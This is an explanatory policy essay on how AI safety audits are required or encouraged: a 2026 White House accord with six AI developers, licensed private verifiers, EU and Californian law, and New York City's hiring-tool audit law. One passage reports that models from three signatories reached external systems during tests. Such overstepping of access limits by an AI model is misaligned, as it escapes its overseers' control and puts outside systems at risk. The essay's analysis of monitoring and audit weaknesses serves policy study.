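On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed an agreement in which each company promised to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. This gave AI auditors six prospective customers, including several of the leading frontier developers. But the agreement is not legally binding, and the main laws on frontier models mostly require developers to describe their safety work, not to hire anyone to check it.

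### The White House accord

The agreement's public name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

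The document is short, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its substance. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
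2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The wording about breaking into systems followed that summer's incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the six signatories had disclosed that their models had reached external systems during tests.

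The third layer is narrower than it sounds because the auditor examines controls that the company designed for itself, much as in a SOC 2 report. Suppose a developer's only control is to have staff review a random 1 per cent of its agents' actions. An auditor who confirms that staff do this can truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even though 99 per cent of dangerous actions would go unreviewed.

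The accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments with "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope, leave out the main risks and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer and independent review of their work.

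Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from competitors who undercut them. Both writers are auditors and would benefit from rules that favour established firms. But their argument is the lemons problem applied to auditors. If buyers cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, they will usually choose the cheaper one.

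Publication would help buyers tell them apart, but the accord does not require it. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company can keep the findings private.

People also disagree about which evaluators deserve trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. An accounting firm would avoid that criticism but might know much less about how models behave.

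A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formal self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". A company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one might still face a complaint under general consumer law for deceiving its customers, but it could avoid that risk by buying a superficial audit.

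### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House published a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the commitments:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
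| By the end of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The schedule sets no deadline for an auditor to finish. The commitment on the board is also weaker than the others, because the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

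Under this timetable a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The auditor might usefully spend that month advising on the standards, but Desai warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it later reviews. Arthur Andersen had this problem at Enron.

By early December, none of the six appears to have named an auditor specifically for the accord. Anthropic already has arrangements with METR and Accenture, and nothing in the accord's text would prevent it from counting either one, so in its case the deadline may not create any new work.

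Satisfying the accord could also cost very little. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that an audit at the lowest of their four levels costs $300,000 to $600,000. Six such audits would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in its work with Accenture. The accord gives companies no additional reason to buy a deeper audit.

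An earlier set of promises had the same gap. In 2023 seven companies, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made safety commitments to the White House, including security testing done partly by independent experts. The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. More than two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user. The 2026 accord goes further by asking every company to have an auditor and a board committee that hears the results. It now has dates, but it still lets each company decide how much its auditor sees.

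### Licensed private verifiers

Some scholars and legislators want governments to license the private organizations that check AI companies. The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) and an earlier paper. They argue that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules and would take too long to update them. They propose that a government instead decide what results it wants, then license private regulators that compete to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which.

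For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum rate of serious accidents per million miles. One private regulator might require particular tests before a car goes on the road, while another might collect data from every car and intervene when near misses increase. Each carmaker would choose the regulator whose methods suited it best. The government would monitor the accident rates of each regulator's clients and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients' rates were too high.

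Later versions call the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces how the idea reached legislators. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom then turned his proposal into model legislation.

In each version, the state sets the safety goals and decides who may act as a verifier. The verifier works out which tests, records and management practices would meet those goals, and certifies developers that have them. The reward for certification varies a good deal, as the table shows.

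| Place | What the measure does | What the developer gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Lets the consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years | Help in defending a lawsuit, but not full immunity | Became law in spring 2026 |
| California (SB 813) | Would have let the attorney general accredit private bodies that set standards | A shield from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for harm | Failed in the 2026 session |
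| Virginia | Tells a state commission to study the model | Nothing yet | Study ordered |
| United States (FRONTIER Act) | Would make the largest frontier developers retain a licensed IVO that reports to federal overseers | Compliance with a legal duty | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not law |

The FRONTIER Act developed from the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the draft as bipartisan. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers working under such a law would have to supply most of the standards themselves.

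The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four measures that would require anyone to buy an audit. Demand under Connecticut's pilot depends on how much developers fear being sued, as it would have under SB 813. Suppose a certificate costs $1 million a year and halves a company's chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $200 million. If that chance is 2 per cent a year, the certificate saves the company an average of $2 million a year and is worth buying. If it is 0.5 per cent, the certificate saves only $500,000 and isn't worth buying. Courts have decided few cases about harm caused by AI, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the real risk.

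A complete shield from lawsuits would make the certificate more valuable, but victims of harm that the verifier's tests missed could not collect compensation, and a certified developer would save no money by preventing that harm. Connecticut avoids the worst of these problems by letting people sue certified companies. This makes its certificate less valuable, so few companies may apply.

### Who should choose the verifier?

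The AI Frontiers essay accepts that private verifiers may understand models better than a government agency would, but objects that under the proposed frameworks developers would typically choose and pay their own. A verifier that demanded more than its competitors would lose customers, so competition, which is supposed to raise standards, could lower them. The Gujarat experiment showed that a government can require audits and bar dishonest auditors, yet still receive false reports if the inspected company hires the auditor.

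The essay proposes replacing certification with compulsory liability insurance. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, as it would a verifier. But an insurer that covered a careless developer would have to pay for any resulting accident, whereas a lenient verifier would lose only its reputation and perhaps its licence.

That is an advantage for losses an insurer can estimate and afford, but a much weaker one for the largest AI risks. The developer's insurer would also need someone to examine the model, and might well hire the same specialists who would otherwise work as verifiers.

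Hadfield and Clark, who support licensing, expected that companies might try to capture their private regulators, and they made the state responsible for preventing this. The state would compare each regulator's results with the government's goals, and a regulator that lost its licence would lose all its clients at once. On this view, who pays a regulator matters less if the state can detect poor work.

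The answer is convincing for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to count, but much less convincing for AI catastrophes. Suppose a strict verifier has two clients that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lenient verifier has two clients that each have a 2 per cent chance. Over five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent among the strict verifier's clients and 18 per cent among the lenient one's. Most of the time, the state would see no catastrophe among either verifier's clients and would have no grounds to take away a licence.

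The state would therefore have to check the verifiers' work directly, for example by repeating some of their tests. It could also assign verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose. Assignment would suit the FRONTIER Act better than Connecticut's voluntary pilot, which a company can leave if it dislikes its verifier.

### What binding law requires now

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive AI law, but it requires less outside checking than many people suppose. The Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run power grids. Makers must show that these systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight before selling them.

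For most of these uses, the maker carries out this assessment itself. The main exception is biometric identification systems, whose makers need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, unless they have fully applied official technical standards. AI inside a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's existing process. The Act therefore creates new work for laboratories that check medical devices and machinery, but few customers for auditors of hiring software.

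Even this work will come later than planned. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that other products use, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and must reduce the risks they find. The Act does not require them to hire an outside evaluator, but the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Since August 2026,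 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

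Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it has a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act, while those that don't sign must convince the Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. The code puts more pressure on its signatories to use outside evaluators than the White House accord does, because a regulator that can fine them can ask what they did. But its exception for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators makes demand depend partly on supply, since more developers can truthfully report finding none if few qualified firms exist.

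California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that used none can say so and still comply. Violations, including false statements, can carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

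An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. In 2024, the governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that included an audit requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require an outside audit.

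Disclosure rules of this kind may still help auditors find customers, as Britain's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 helped boiler insurers and California's data-breach law helped security firms. Those laws gave boiler owners and companies a reason to fear the next explosion or breach. But a published statement that no outsider tested a model will have the same effect only if customers, insurers or courts hold it against the developer.

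### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried requiring audits of AI. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or employees unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

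The core of the audit is a simple calculation called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most often selected group

If a tool recommends 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

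*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18, about 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision, which the city's rules interpret narrowly. A tool counts if, for example, its score outweighs every other factor. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The 18 employers that published audits could be all of those that used a covered tool or, if 180 of the 391 used one, only a tenth of them. An outsider cannot find out which is true, and the study's title refers to this problem.

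The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, later examined the city's enforcement. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) covers the two years to June 2025. In that period, the responsible department received only two complaints about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and three quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

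Complaints were a poor way to enforce this law. A rejected applicant rarely knows whether software made the decision, and an employer that ignores the audit requirement may well ignore the notice requirement too.

The city can impose fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day's use counting separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 250 working days could therefore owe about $374,000. Avoiding that fine would justify a $20,000 audit if the chance of being caught was above about 5 per cent. With 32 reviews and one finding in two years, most employers could safely assume that their own chance was lower.

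Publishing a bad result also creates legal risk, because an impact ratio of 0.6 on a company's website is useful evidence for an applicant who wants to sue for discrimination under older laws. An employer with a biased tool therefore has more reason to avoid the audit than one with a fair tool, and the published audits probably come disproportionately from employers with good results.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with New York City's Local Law 144 and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software suppliers, and practitioners disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law bars auditors who helped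 to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or supplier, but it requires no licence or professional qualification.

The audit requirement in the American securities laws of the 1930s was much easier to enforce than New York City's requirement for hiring tools. A company selling new securities had to file its audited accounts with a regulator first, so the regulator could see that an audit was missing before any investor bought a share. An employer can start using a hiring tool without telling the city, which must then find out both that the tool exists and that the law covers it.

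The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem because it would apply to a few very large developers that cannot plausibly claim to be exempt, and their verifiers would report to federal overseers. It will also be easy to see by January whether each of the six companies in the White House accord has announced an auditor. But employers in New York at least had to publish a summary of the auditor's findings.
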